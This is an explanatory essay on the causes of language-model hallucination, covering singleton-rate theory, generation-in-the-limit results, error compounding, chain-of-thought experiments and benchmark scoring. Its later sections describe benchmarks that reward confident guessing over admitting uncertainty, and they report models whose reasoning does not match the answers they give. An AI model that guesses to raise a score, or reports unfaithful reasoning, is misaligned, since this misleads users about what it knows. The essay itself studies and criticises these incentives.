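If calibration pushes models towards hallucination, making a model less calibrated should make it hallucinate less. Miao and Kearns tested this by repeating a random 5% of the training examples ten times each near the end of training. In T5-Small, with a singleton rate of about 28%, hallucination fell by roughly 40%. They attribute this to the model becoming overconfident about the repeated facts and generating them more often, which left less probability for guesses. The model's accuracy when asked about specific facts stayed about the same. With ordinary training, accuracy kept improving slowly, but hallucination remained high.

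The 40% figure probably doesn't apply to today's chatbots. T5 has a separate component for reading the input, while GPT-2 has the same basic design as most current LLMs. In both GPT-2 models, repeating examples late in training made hallucination worse, while repeating them early reduced it by 8% to 10%. Repetition could also make a model bring up the repeated facts when they aren't relevant.

The study is good evidence that the singleton rate matters in settings built to resemble the theory. It is weaker evidence about large models trained on the web, where facts overlap and a document may contain hundreds of them. *PNAS* lists two reviewers, whose initials and affiliations match those of Kalai and Vempala. They are obvious experts to ask, but the study would be more convincing if reviewers with no stake in the theory had examined it.

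### What a model gives up by avoiding falsehoods

A model could avoid these errors by never stating anything that isn't in its training data, but then it could never state a new truth either. Under the original assumptions it would lose little, because almost none of the unseen statements it could make are true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that these assumptions leave practically no room for discovery.

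The "frontier" is the set of unseen statements that the data make plausible without settling whether they are true. If a share γ of the frontier statements a model makes are true, it makes γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for every falsehood. That is one discovery per falsehood at γ = 1/2, and one per nine falsehoods at γ = 1/10.

The researchers trained models from two open-weight families to propose chemical formulas with given properties and DNA changes with given effects. The correct answers came from data published after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Training sets with more singletons consistently led to more discoveries, even after the researchers controlled for how varied the training data were. Singletons may therefore help a model produce ideas that are new and correct, even though they also raise the minimum hallucination rate. That tradeoff is good in a laboratory, where researchers can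 test the proposals before anyone presents them as facts, but bad for a patient asking about a drug.

Another line of research studies the same trade-off without probabilities. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a game in which an opponent secretly picks a "language", meaning an infinite set of strings, from a list of candidates. The opponent then reveals the language's strings one by one. After each, the algorithm must produce a string that belongs to the language and has not yet appeared. The algorithm gets no feedback, and it wins if it eventually stops making mistakes.

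Suppose the candidates are the positive whole numbers, the even numbers, the multiples of four, the multiples of eight and so on, and the opponent has revealed 8, 16 and 24. The algorithm can safely answer 32 without knowing which candidate is correct, because 32 belongs to every candidate that fits the examples. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that some algorithm wins this game for every countable list of candidates (one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on). This is surprising because Gold and Angluin had shown that identifying the language is usually impossible.

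However, their algorithm may succeed by generating text from an ever narrower part of the language. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, compare this to a chatbot that only outputs "I am a language model". They prove that for most lists of candidates, a large class of models, including next-token predictors, can't both avoid falsehoods and eventually cover all of the language's unseen text.

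How much breadth an algorithm must lose depends on how breadth is measured. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) measures it as the share of the language that an algorithm eventually produces, which can be zero for the original algorithm. Later work found an algorithm that achieves at least one half for every countable list of languages. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, explain why no algorithm can guarantee more: it is not allowed to repeat the opponent's examples, and these could take up the other half. But an algorithm can cover half of a language on average and still leave long stretches of it untouched. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) shows that the conflict between truth and breadth returns if good coverage is required everywhere.

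Panigrahi and colleagues find that letting an algorithm keep making errors forever, at a limited rate, makes breadth possible for some lists of languages where it would otherwise be impossible. But all of those lists are uncountable, and any list of languages that computer programs can define is countable. The researchers also construct a case in which an algorithm achieves no breadth, however many errors it makes.

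These results concern what is possible with unlimited time and examples, so they don't provide error rates for real models. The conflict they describe is fundamental to learning from correct examples alone. Kalavasis and colleagues show that an algorithm can achieve both truth and full breadth for any countable list of languages if it also receives examples of strings outside the language. Pretraining provides no such examples, but post-training can, whenever somebody marks an answer as wrong.

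### Finished assistants and unfamiliar questions

The lower bound on birthday errors applies to a base model, which has had only pretraining. Kalai and Vempala warned against taking their result as proof that hallucination is inevitable. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything avoids the bound because its output looks nothing like the training text, which makes its δ large.

A more useful model avoids the error bound in the same way. Suppose it gives the correct date for every birthday in the corpus and outputs "I don't know" for everyone else. If the missing mass is 20%, then in 20% of cases the training distribution gives a date where this model abstains, so its δ is about 0.20. Subtracting that from the singleton rate leaves no minimum error rate.

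By everyday standards this model is perfectly honest about its uncertainty, but it is miscalibrated in the theorem's sense, which requires a model to match the text it learned from. A model can stop matching that text without becoming overconfident, so post-training can in principle remove these errors. It seems to have largely done so for short questions in Gemini 4 Argon.

The theorems also assume that the mix of prompts is the same in use as in training. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when it differs, but they don't prove how many more, and the error rate could also fall. Suppose the singleton rate for birthdays is 20%, but 60% of users' questions are about people the corpus never mentions. A base model that guesses would then be wrong nearly 60% of the time. If users asked almost entirely about celebrities, it would be wrong far less than 20% of the time.

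Some unfamiliar prompts don't fit the birthday model. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a text beginning "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". No list of names would make it true, and a sensible continuation would have to retract the opening, which ordinary documents rarely do. The invented software package "dotenv-vault-lite" poses much the same problem.

Distribution shift also undermines the argument for a small calibration gap. Pretraining reduces δ only for prompts distributed as they are in the corpus. On prompts that the corpus hardly contains, δ could be large, and the theorem would guarantee very little. The model might abstain, or it might make things up far more often than the singleton rate suggests. This depends on how it generalises from its training examples, which the singleton rate doesn't measure.

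## The view that models fail away from patterns in their training data

Several critics think the main problem is how models respond to questions unlike those they learned from. In their view, current models reproduce and blend patterns in their training data, and fail when a task is too far from those patterns. "Fundamental" here means built into the present way of learning from examples.

### What the critics argue

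The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise well between their training examples and poorly beyond them. In a 1998 experiment, he trained a network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which all end in 0. When given an odd number, the network changed the final 1 to a 0. Most people would have inferred the rule "copy the number", but "copy the number and end with 0" fits the even numbers just as well.

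In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, a 2024 interview, neural network pioneer Yann LeCun argues that developers can train a model on perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but the remaining possibilities are so numerous that training covers only a tiny share of them. Outside that share, he says, the model will "spew complete nonsense". He also argues that errors accumulate as an answer gets longer. He was still as critical in September 2025, when he told a seminar that such models "are doomed" and "cannot be made factual", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

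In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) turned this kind of criticism into testable predictions. Because next-token prediction favours likely text, they expected models to do better when a task is common and when the right answer is a likely string of words, even in tasks where neither should matter.

One such task is a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common on the internet than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a message with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." With a shift of 12, it decoded the same message as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It also decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when the answer was an unlikely string of words. Reversing a list of words is even simpler,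 but GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 97% to 53% when the result was an unlikely sequence.

A follow-up by McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better on rare tasks than earlier models. For example, it was 99.9% accurate at forming acronyms from the second letter of each word, about the same as from the first. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. Reasoning had largely solved the problem of unusual instructions, at least on easy tasks, but had only reduced the pull towards likely answers. That pull plausibly causes some hallucination, because it is misleading when the truth is surprising. These results are two years old, however, and o1 is far behind current models.

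### Whether errors compound

LeCun's argument about accumulating errors takes one line of algebra. If each token has a probability e of taking an answer off course, the probability that all n tokens are right is

(1 − e)ⁿ

At an error rate of 0.1% per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens is entirely correct 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts. Training can lower the error rate, but as long as it stays above some fixed positive number, a long enough answer will almost certainly contain an error.

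The algebra is correct. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists its three assumptions: every token has the same error rate, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. LeCun himself calls independence "a very strong assumption".

The result can be very different if errors are not independent. Suppose that errors still average one per 1,000 tokens but come in bursts of ten, because one false premise leads to others. Then 90% of 1,000-token answers contain no errors. At a given average error rate, snowballing concentrates the errors in fewer answers, which makes those answers worse but leaves more answers entirely correct.

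Concentrating the same number of errors on fewer tokens barely changes the chance of getting every token right. If one expected error is spread over only 90 tokens, each has an error rate of about 1.1%, and the chance of getting them all right is again 37%. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that only 5% to 10% of tokens, such as those in factual claims, depend on distant context, and that errors on the rest become negligible. The decay slows in their model because they also assume that the number of these key tokens grows more slowly than the text. They acknowledge that they have not fitted the model to data. If key tokens were always 9% of a text, the decay would be exponential again.

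Recovery from errors makes the biggest difference. Suppose a model goes off course with a probability of 0.1% at each token and, once off course, gets back with a probability of 1%. Its chance of being on course settles at

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.001) ≈ 91%

and stays there however long the answer is. This is the chance that the answer ends well, not that everything in it is true. For a user who reads only the conclusion of a long chain of thought, the ending is what counts. Someone reading a long report produced in the same way would still come across the false statements, and explicit corrections would contradict some of them.

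Models do recover from some errors. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that models with 7 billion to 671 billion parameters could all correct some of the mistakes that researchers planted in their reasoning, including models that developers had not advertised as trained to do so. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) starts from the observation that models reliably fix an error when the prompt attributes it to somebody else, but miss the same error in their own output. Adding the word "Wait" reduced this blind spot by 89.3%, so models can evidently have the ability to find their mistakes without using it.

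A LessWrong discussion, *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, contains a more careful version of LeCun's worry. One participant thought "inner monologue works" was a sufficient reply, since a model that writes out its reasoning can fix its mistakes. Another answered that long outputs still drift away from the training data, because small differences between the model's probabilities and those of human text multiply until a typical long output would be extremely improbable as human writing. That's true, but improbable text is not necessarily false. Two honest historians writing about the same war will also diverge in this way, so drift is harmful only if models handle unfamiliar text badly.

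### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many critics, including Marcus, welcomed as confirmation of their view. It tested reasoning models on puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. According to the summary in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), the models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, after which their success rate dropped to zero.

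A model's accuracy can collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of understanding. Solving the puzzle with D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. If a model had a constant 1% chance of error on each move and never corrected its mistakes, it would solve the puzzle 73% of the time with five disks, 28% with seven and 0.6% with nine.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* argues that the models Apple tested failed at execution, meaning that they had the right plan but made mistakes carrying it out. To test execution alone, the researchers gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best model answering without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. In a separate test with reasoning switched on,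 GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, and Claude 4 Sonnet carried out 432.

The formula behind LeCun's pessimism can therefore also support optimism. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row without error. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693.

Meyerson and colleagues went much further by changing the system around the model. They solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single error. Their system used a separate request for each move and sampled answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If the model has one right answer with probability p and one wrong alternative, the right one wins with probability

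pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p at 99%, requiring a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of completing all the moves correctly, and a lead of four gives 99%. But the researchers divided the task into steps themselves, and the method works only if the right move is the most likely one. Voting would not help with the consistent errors that Tan and colleagues found, because extra votes would go to the same wrong answer.

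One of Apple's findings is harder to attribute to errors in execution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a Hanoi puzzle that takes 31 moves but failed at a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11, so length cannot explain the failure. The river puzzle does have a solution, although critics correctly pointed out that some of the study's larger ones do not. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that river puzzles of this size may be rare on the web, so the model may have failed because it was less familiar with them.

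### Letter puzzles with known training data

Checking that explanation would require access to Claude's training data. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided the problem by training models from scratch in an artificial environment called DataAlchemy. Its texts are strings of letters, and its main experiments use two operations:

- Rotation replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on, continuing from Z to A. APPLE becomes NCCYR.
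- Position shift moves the first letter to the end. APPLE becomes PPLEA.

Each question gives a string and usually two operations. The model writes the intermediate string, as a short chain of thought, and then the answer. Given APPLE and "rotate, then shift", it should write NCCYR and then CCYRN. The models mostly worked with four-letter strings.

| Operations in the test | Reasoning and answer both exactly right |
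|---|---|
| Same combinations as in training | 100% |
| New combination of known operations | 0.01% |
| One known and one unknown operation | 0% |
| Only unknown operations | 0% |

The second row is the informative one because its models had trained on both operations. We learn little from the last two rows, since a model trained only on rotation cannot work out what the symbol for a position shift means, and neither could a person.

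One test used a model trained on every combination except "rotate, then rotate". Rotating a letter 13 places through the alphabet twice returns the same letter, so the answer for APPLE should be APPLE. The model's reasoning was right every time, but its answer was right only 0.01% of the time. Zhao and colleagues explain that the model follows the most similar sequence from training, "rotate, then shift". It correctly writes NCCYR after the first step, which is the same in both sequences, but then shifts instead of rotating and answers CCYRN.

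Other models gave correct answers with incorrect reasoning. One model, trained only on "rotate, then shift", was tested on "shift, then rotate". Given APPLE, it should have written PPLEA as the intermediate string, but it again rotated first and wrote NCCYR. Its final answers were still correct 100% of the time, because rotation changes the letters and a position shift changes only their order, so both sequences end in CCYRN.

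The researchers then added an operation that reverses the string. Reversing and then shifting gives a different result from shifting and then reversing. When a model was trained on one order and tested on the other, its reasoning and answers were wrong every time. The earlier right answers had therefore depended on the original two operations, which happened to give the same result in either order.

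Even the 0.01% is a coincidence. Rotating twice and "rotate, then shift" give the same output for 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or 0.006%, which rounds to 0.01%. For example, both leave ANAN unchanged.

Changes in length caused similar failures. Models trained on four-letter strings got no answers right for strings of two, three, five or six letters. Asked to rotate and shift IGLLQ, one model answered TYYV, which has four letters like its training strings, instead of TYYDV. Models trained on two operations also tended to write two reasoning steps when the question required only one. Grouping the training text so that its length varied made the models more flexible.

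In the format tests, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced symbols in the questions. Accuracy fell steadily as they changed more symbols, and insertions reduced it the most. Changes to the letters or operations lowered accuracy more than changes to the surrounding text. Some of these failures are weak evidence against the models, since a question with a letter replaced by noise may not have an obvious right answer.

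The models recovered quickly from the failure on new combinations. Further training in which the new combination made up about 0.015% of the data was enough. Zhao and colleagues call this a patch that slightly enlarges the familiar region. But the models were much closer to having fully separated the two operations, which would require no new examples, than to being a lookup table, which would require one for nearly every string. The extra training helped less with unfamiliar arrangements of letters, where it worked only for strings close to those in the new examples.

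### Small models and narrow training

Critics of such experiments reply that small or narrowly trained models are a poor guide to commercial ones. Zhao and colleagues trained models of 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch, using only letter puzzles. As with Marcus's network, the training data fitted more than one rule. If no example contains two rotations in a row, the rules "carry out both operations as written" and "always include a shift" fit equally well. A web corpus contains far more combinations, which should favour the general rule.

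Zhao and colleagues also tested two pretrained models. After fine-tuning on the puzzles, Llama 3 8B got 8.52% of new combinations right and Qwen3 14B got 0.01%. This partly answers the objection about size, and the larger models trained from scratch were no more robust to big shifts than the smaller ones. But the fine-tuning took 24,000 steps of 128 examples, or about 3 million examples of one kind of puzzle. So much repetition could have trained the models to stop using more general skills they already had. A better test would be to explain both operations to a current model in an ordinary prompt and ask for a new combination, without fine-tuning.

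The experiment shows that a model can produce tidy reasoning by copying a familiar sequence, and that it can reach a right answer through reasoning that doesn't follow the instructions. It doesn't measure how often either happens in a broadly trained model.

### What the theory establishes

Zhao and colleagues support their interpretation with a theorem. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

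R_test is the average loss, or penalty for errors, on the test questions, and R_train is the loss on n training examples. B is the largest possible loss on one question. Δ measures how much the two distributions differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common.

Suppose each wrong answer has a loss of 1, the model makes no errors on a million training examples, Δ is 0.05, and δ is 1%. The theorem then limits the test error rate to about 10.2%. This limit rises with Δ, but the actual error rate need not, and a model that had learned the general rule would still make no errors.

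When Δ is 0.5 or more, the upper limit on the error rate is at least 100%, so it rules out no error rate. In the test of new combinations, no test question could have appeared in training, so Δ is 1. The theorem therefore provides no information about the experiment's most striking result.

The proof has another gap, which the Rote Memorizer of Suzuki and colleagues illustrates. That algorithm gets every training question right, so R_train is 0. If the test questions come from the same distribution, Δ is also 0, and the theorem implies very few errors when n is large. But the Rote Memorizer returns a blank for every question it hasn't stored, and those could make up nearly the whole test. The proof treats the model's performance on the training examples as representative, even though training fitted the model to them. Measuring the first loss on held-out questions would fix this.

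According to a second theorem, the chance of success falls exponentially as a task becomes more novel. Its proof assumes that each new letter, operation or combination multiplies the chance of success by a number below one. Exponential decline follows almost immediately from that assumption, so the argument depends on the experiments.

### When a familiar association overrides the question

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) argues that associations common in training can outweigh what a prompt requires. For example, when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, which makes sense for most short trips but leaves the car at home. On 500 everyday questions of this kind, Gemini chose the wrong action 3.6% of the time, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%.

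Their larger test has 2,925 questions. Each gives a description that broadly fits two similar scientists, plus one fact that rules out one of them. The researchers tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 without web search. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, depending on the model and how much it reasoned.

Missing knowledge explains only some of these errors. The researchers also asked about the deciding facts separately. With little reasoning, Claude answered both simpler questions correctly in 76% of cases, but it still picked the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. These wrong picks made up 61% of all its errors. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, no model was wrong more than 3.4% of the time. More reasoning cut Claude's error rate from 23.9% to 6.2% but GPT-5.2's only from 11.8% to 10.3%, and Gemini's rose slightly.

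Hu and colleagues attribute such errors to frequency. If training text links special relativity to Einstein often enough, that link can outweigh the words "did not formulate" in the prompt. But their theorem assumes that the rest of the prompt does not change the relative plausibility of the two candidates, which is very nearly the same as assuming the failure it is supposed to explain.

Hu and colleagues could not measure how often the relevant associations appeared in training. All the models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, which is the opposite of what the simplest version of their idea predicts. For GPT-5.2 with more reasoning, the error rate was 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the others. They suggest that more specific associations are responsible, such as those between a person and an award, which is plausible but untested. Their evidence that models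 fail to use facts they have is much stronger than their evidence about the cause.

### New theorems and ordinary research

A participant in the LessWrong discussion predicted that scientific papers would be much harder for models than forum posts, because papers rarely show how their writers noticed and corrected mistakes. Results from late 2026 severely test that prediction.

*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) presented a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart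 of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026).

These results are very hard to reconcile with LeCun's description of a model as a "giant lookup table". No training document could have contained the solution to an open problem. For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, much of the literature assumed the opposite of what Claude found, so following the most common pattern would have led it away from the answer. A single wrong step can ruin a proof, so systems that produce long, correct proofs must either make very few errors or recover from them, perhaps with the help of a proof checker.

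They are weaker evidence about reliability. Laboratories announce the problems their models solve, so the number of failed attempts is unknown. New theorems can also come from new combinations of familiar techniques. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), Lance Fortnow reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The necessary ideas may have been close to existing ones, although a proof is also easier to find once people know that one exists. Still, the DataAlchemy models could not combine known steps in a new way, so even proofs of this kind would go beyond what those models could do.

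Epoch AI (November 2026) found much less originality in everyday research. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. Against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

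One would expect this if models still rely on familiar patterns, and it shows that benchmark scores can hide large differences in less standard work. But human researchers reuse ideas too, and Epoch graded the quality of the work, not the number of falsehoods. The tasks also define success less clearly than mathematics does. A failed proof has an identifiable gap, which is a reason to try again, whereas a mediocre research report, like the advice to walk to the car wash, can look finished on the first attempt.

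Models are less reliable when the right answer is unlikely or a familiar association suggests a wrong one, but there is now strong evidence that they do not produce only nonsense outside their training data. Unfamiliarity alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will fail. A model may solve a problem that nobody has solved before and still get an everyday question wrong because the question closely resembles a more common one.

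## The view that scoring rewards guessing and can be changed

A model that lacks the right answer could still say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that models often guess because most tests score an abstention as badly as an error. Developers use test scores to choose training data, network designs and algorithms, and to decide which model to release, so guessing tends to persist because it raises scores. On this view, hallucination in finished assistants is entrenched but not inevitable.

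### Why guessing pays

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for any other response. If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, its expected scores are:

- abstaining: 0
- guessing: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Some answer always has at least a small chance of being right, so p is above zero and guessing scores better on average than not answering. The gain can be tiny, as with birthdays, where a random guess is right about once in 365 times. Over 3,650 unknown birthdays, a guessing model would gain about 10 points and make about 3,640 false statements. Giving the model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive, because when a search fails, the model still has to choose whether to guess.

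*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that the argument is strongest for multiple-choice tests. A model that knows nothing still has a one-in-four chance of answering a four-option question correctly, but it needs some idea of the answer to write a working program. The paper also notes that the same scoring rule can enter training directly. When developers use school mathematics problems for reinforcement learning, "I don't know" typically gets zero reward, as does any other response without the right number.

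### How large a penalty

The obvious remedy is to take points off for errors. If a wrong answer costs L points, the expected score for guessing is

p − L(1 − p)

Abstaining still scores 0, so a model should answer only if

p > L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 1, it should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. (In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues pair 75% with a penalty of 2, which is a misprint.)

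Giving credit for abstention has the same effect as penalizing errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0.75 and an error earns 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3, so the best strategy is the same as with a 3-point penalty for errors.

Several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT have penalized wrong answers, and researchers have long applied such penalties to language models. Kalai and colleagues' new proposal is to include the penalty in the question itself. They call such a question an open rubric. For example, it could include instructions that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right.

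Stating the penalty matters because no single penalty suits every use. Making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up the weight limit of a lift. If the penalty is hidden, a model that guesses readily scores best when the penalty is low, and one that often declines to answer scores best when it is high. A model that is told the penalty can adjust, so one model could score best at every level. The preprint calls this skill "behavioral calibration". Evaluators can test for it by comparing a model's right and wrong answers at different penalties, without asking the model for a probability.

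### Ten influential benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The ten included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (very hard questions from experts in many fields).

The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. A made-up answer could therefore still score higher than a reply that admits to not knowing.

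HLE also reports how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, but this is a poor measure of hallucination. A model that got every question wrong and stated 0% confidence in each answer would have a perfect calibration score.

Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and the people who picked them had an argument to make. But major developers cite these tests when they release models, and *The Missing "I Don't Know"* found the same problem in four other well-known benchmarks, including GSM8K.

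Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a good hallucination test would not be enough, so they want to change the main benchmarks. Abstaining when uncertain lowers a model's score on every test that counts only right answers. By contrast, a single test can stop a model from opening too many replies with "Certainly", because dropping the word doesn't lower its score on other tests.

### What a simple filter does to the scores

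They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, with and without their two-answer filter, which returns "I don't know" when a model's two answers disagree. Each cell below gives the average score without the filter, then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Penalty of 1, not stated | No penalty, stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
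| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

For GPT-5, the filter lowered ordinary accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42 but raised the score with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer from 0.05 to 0.28. These figures imply that wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to about 14%. Most users would probably accept 7 percentage points fewer right answers to get 30 points fewer wrong ones. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the filter for all four models.

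With open rubrics, the filter helped every model at every penalty above zero. Abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so at zero the researchers replaced the filter with a procedure that picks the better of the two answers. This also helped every model, but it might well have raised accuracy on the ordinary test too, so the change from a loss to a gain may be due as much to the new procedure as to the open rubric.

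Stating a penalty of 1 also helped without the filter, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models generally abstained more as the penalty rose. When told that errors carried no penalty, Claude Opus 4.5 abstained less and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, so by default it had been holding back many right answers.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four unfiltered models scored below zero, so a program that always says "I don't know" would have beaten them. A model with accurate confidence estimates would not score below zero on average, because it would answer only when its expected score was positive. Without such estimates, even a model that is usually right can score below zero. On the ordinary test, Gemini 3 Pro answered almost every question and got about 72% of its answers right, which is good for questions this obscure but below the 75% needed to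 break even at a penalty of 3.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores would discourage a developer from adopting the filter, but not that any developer has rejected one for this reason. There is some circumstantial evidence that these scores matter. Google's launch announcement for Gemini 3 gave the model's accuracy on SimpleQA, although the test's creators did not intend accuracy to be the headline figure.

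### A cautious model and a bold one

OpenAI's own products provide a clearer example. Kalai and colleagues ran two of its small models, GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini, on the same questions:

| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, no rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
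| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

GPT-5-mini scores lower than o4-mini on ordinary accuracy, although o4-mini is wrong nearly four times as often. When the question states that errors carry no penalty, GPT-5-mini answers almost everything and scores slightly higher than o4-mini. Its lower accuracy therefore came from leaving more questions unanswered, not from having less knowledge.

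But the last two rows also show a weakness in the proposal. Under an open rubric with no penalty for wrong answers, the two models look almost the same, even though by default one is wrong on 21% of the questions and the other on 77%. The open rubric removes the cautious model's disadvantage, but a test has to penalize wrong answers to give that model credit for its better default behavior.

The comparison is also a counterexample to the strongest version of the incentive argument. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate on this test than its predecessor, so accuracy is evidently not the only factor in the company's release decisions.

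### Objections from ordinary use

People who use chatbots rarely state how sure they want the model to be. Kalai and colleagues concede this, and accept that tests without a stated rule are closer to real use. The company running a chatbot can partly address the problem by setting a confidence threshold in the system message, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first question. For example, a hospital could require 95% certainty, while the maker of a brainstorming tool could require none. But a model could learn to follow stated thresholds perfectly and still guess in the many conversations where nobody has set one.

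For those cases, Kalai and colleagues suggest tests with hidden penalties suited to the context, to measure whether a model can tell how serious an error would be. Agreeing on the penalties is difficult. Developers might reasonably object to losing points under a rule that nobody told them or their models about.

Users may also leave a chatbot that often says "I don't know", because they notice when it declines to answer but often can't tell when a rival's confident answer is wrong. This is a serious commercial problem, and better benchmarks wouldn't remove it. But it may be smaller than GPT-5-mini's 63% abstention rate on SimpleQA suggests, because that benchmark is much harder than most everyday requests. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) found that the 31 models it studied rarely abstained on two easier benchmarks, even when wrong answers lost points.

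Models also have more useful options than a flat refusal. One that doesn't know a date might still know that it was in autumn, or could present its answer as a guess. *Check The Scoreboard* borrowed a method from education that rewards this. The model always answers, but it also rates its confidence:

| Stated confidence | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | +1 | 0 |
| Medium | +2 | −2 |
| High | +3 | −6 |

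Medium confidence gives a higher expected score than low when the chance of being right is above two-thirds, and high confidence gives the highest above 80%. Under this rule, a wrong guess loses no points if the model labels it as a guess, and a labeled guess is arguably closer to what a user wants than silence.

Estimating uncertainty also takes more computing power. The filter needs two answers and a judgement, so it makes about three times as many model calls as a single answer. The SimpleQA experiment cost $2,779, or roughly 3 cents per filtered answer. That is trivial for a question about a drug dose but a lot for a free chatbot that handles millions of questions a day. Asking a model to state its confidence along with its answer is much cheaper, but it only helps if the stated confidence is reliable.

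Kalai and colleagues argue that a model can need much less computation to estimate whether it can answer a question than to answer it correctly. A small model that has learned no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, whereas one that has learned some has to work out how likely its answer is to be right. By the same reasoning, abstaining well could become harder as a model learns more, at least for a while.

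### Who has adopted error penalties

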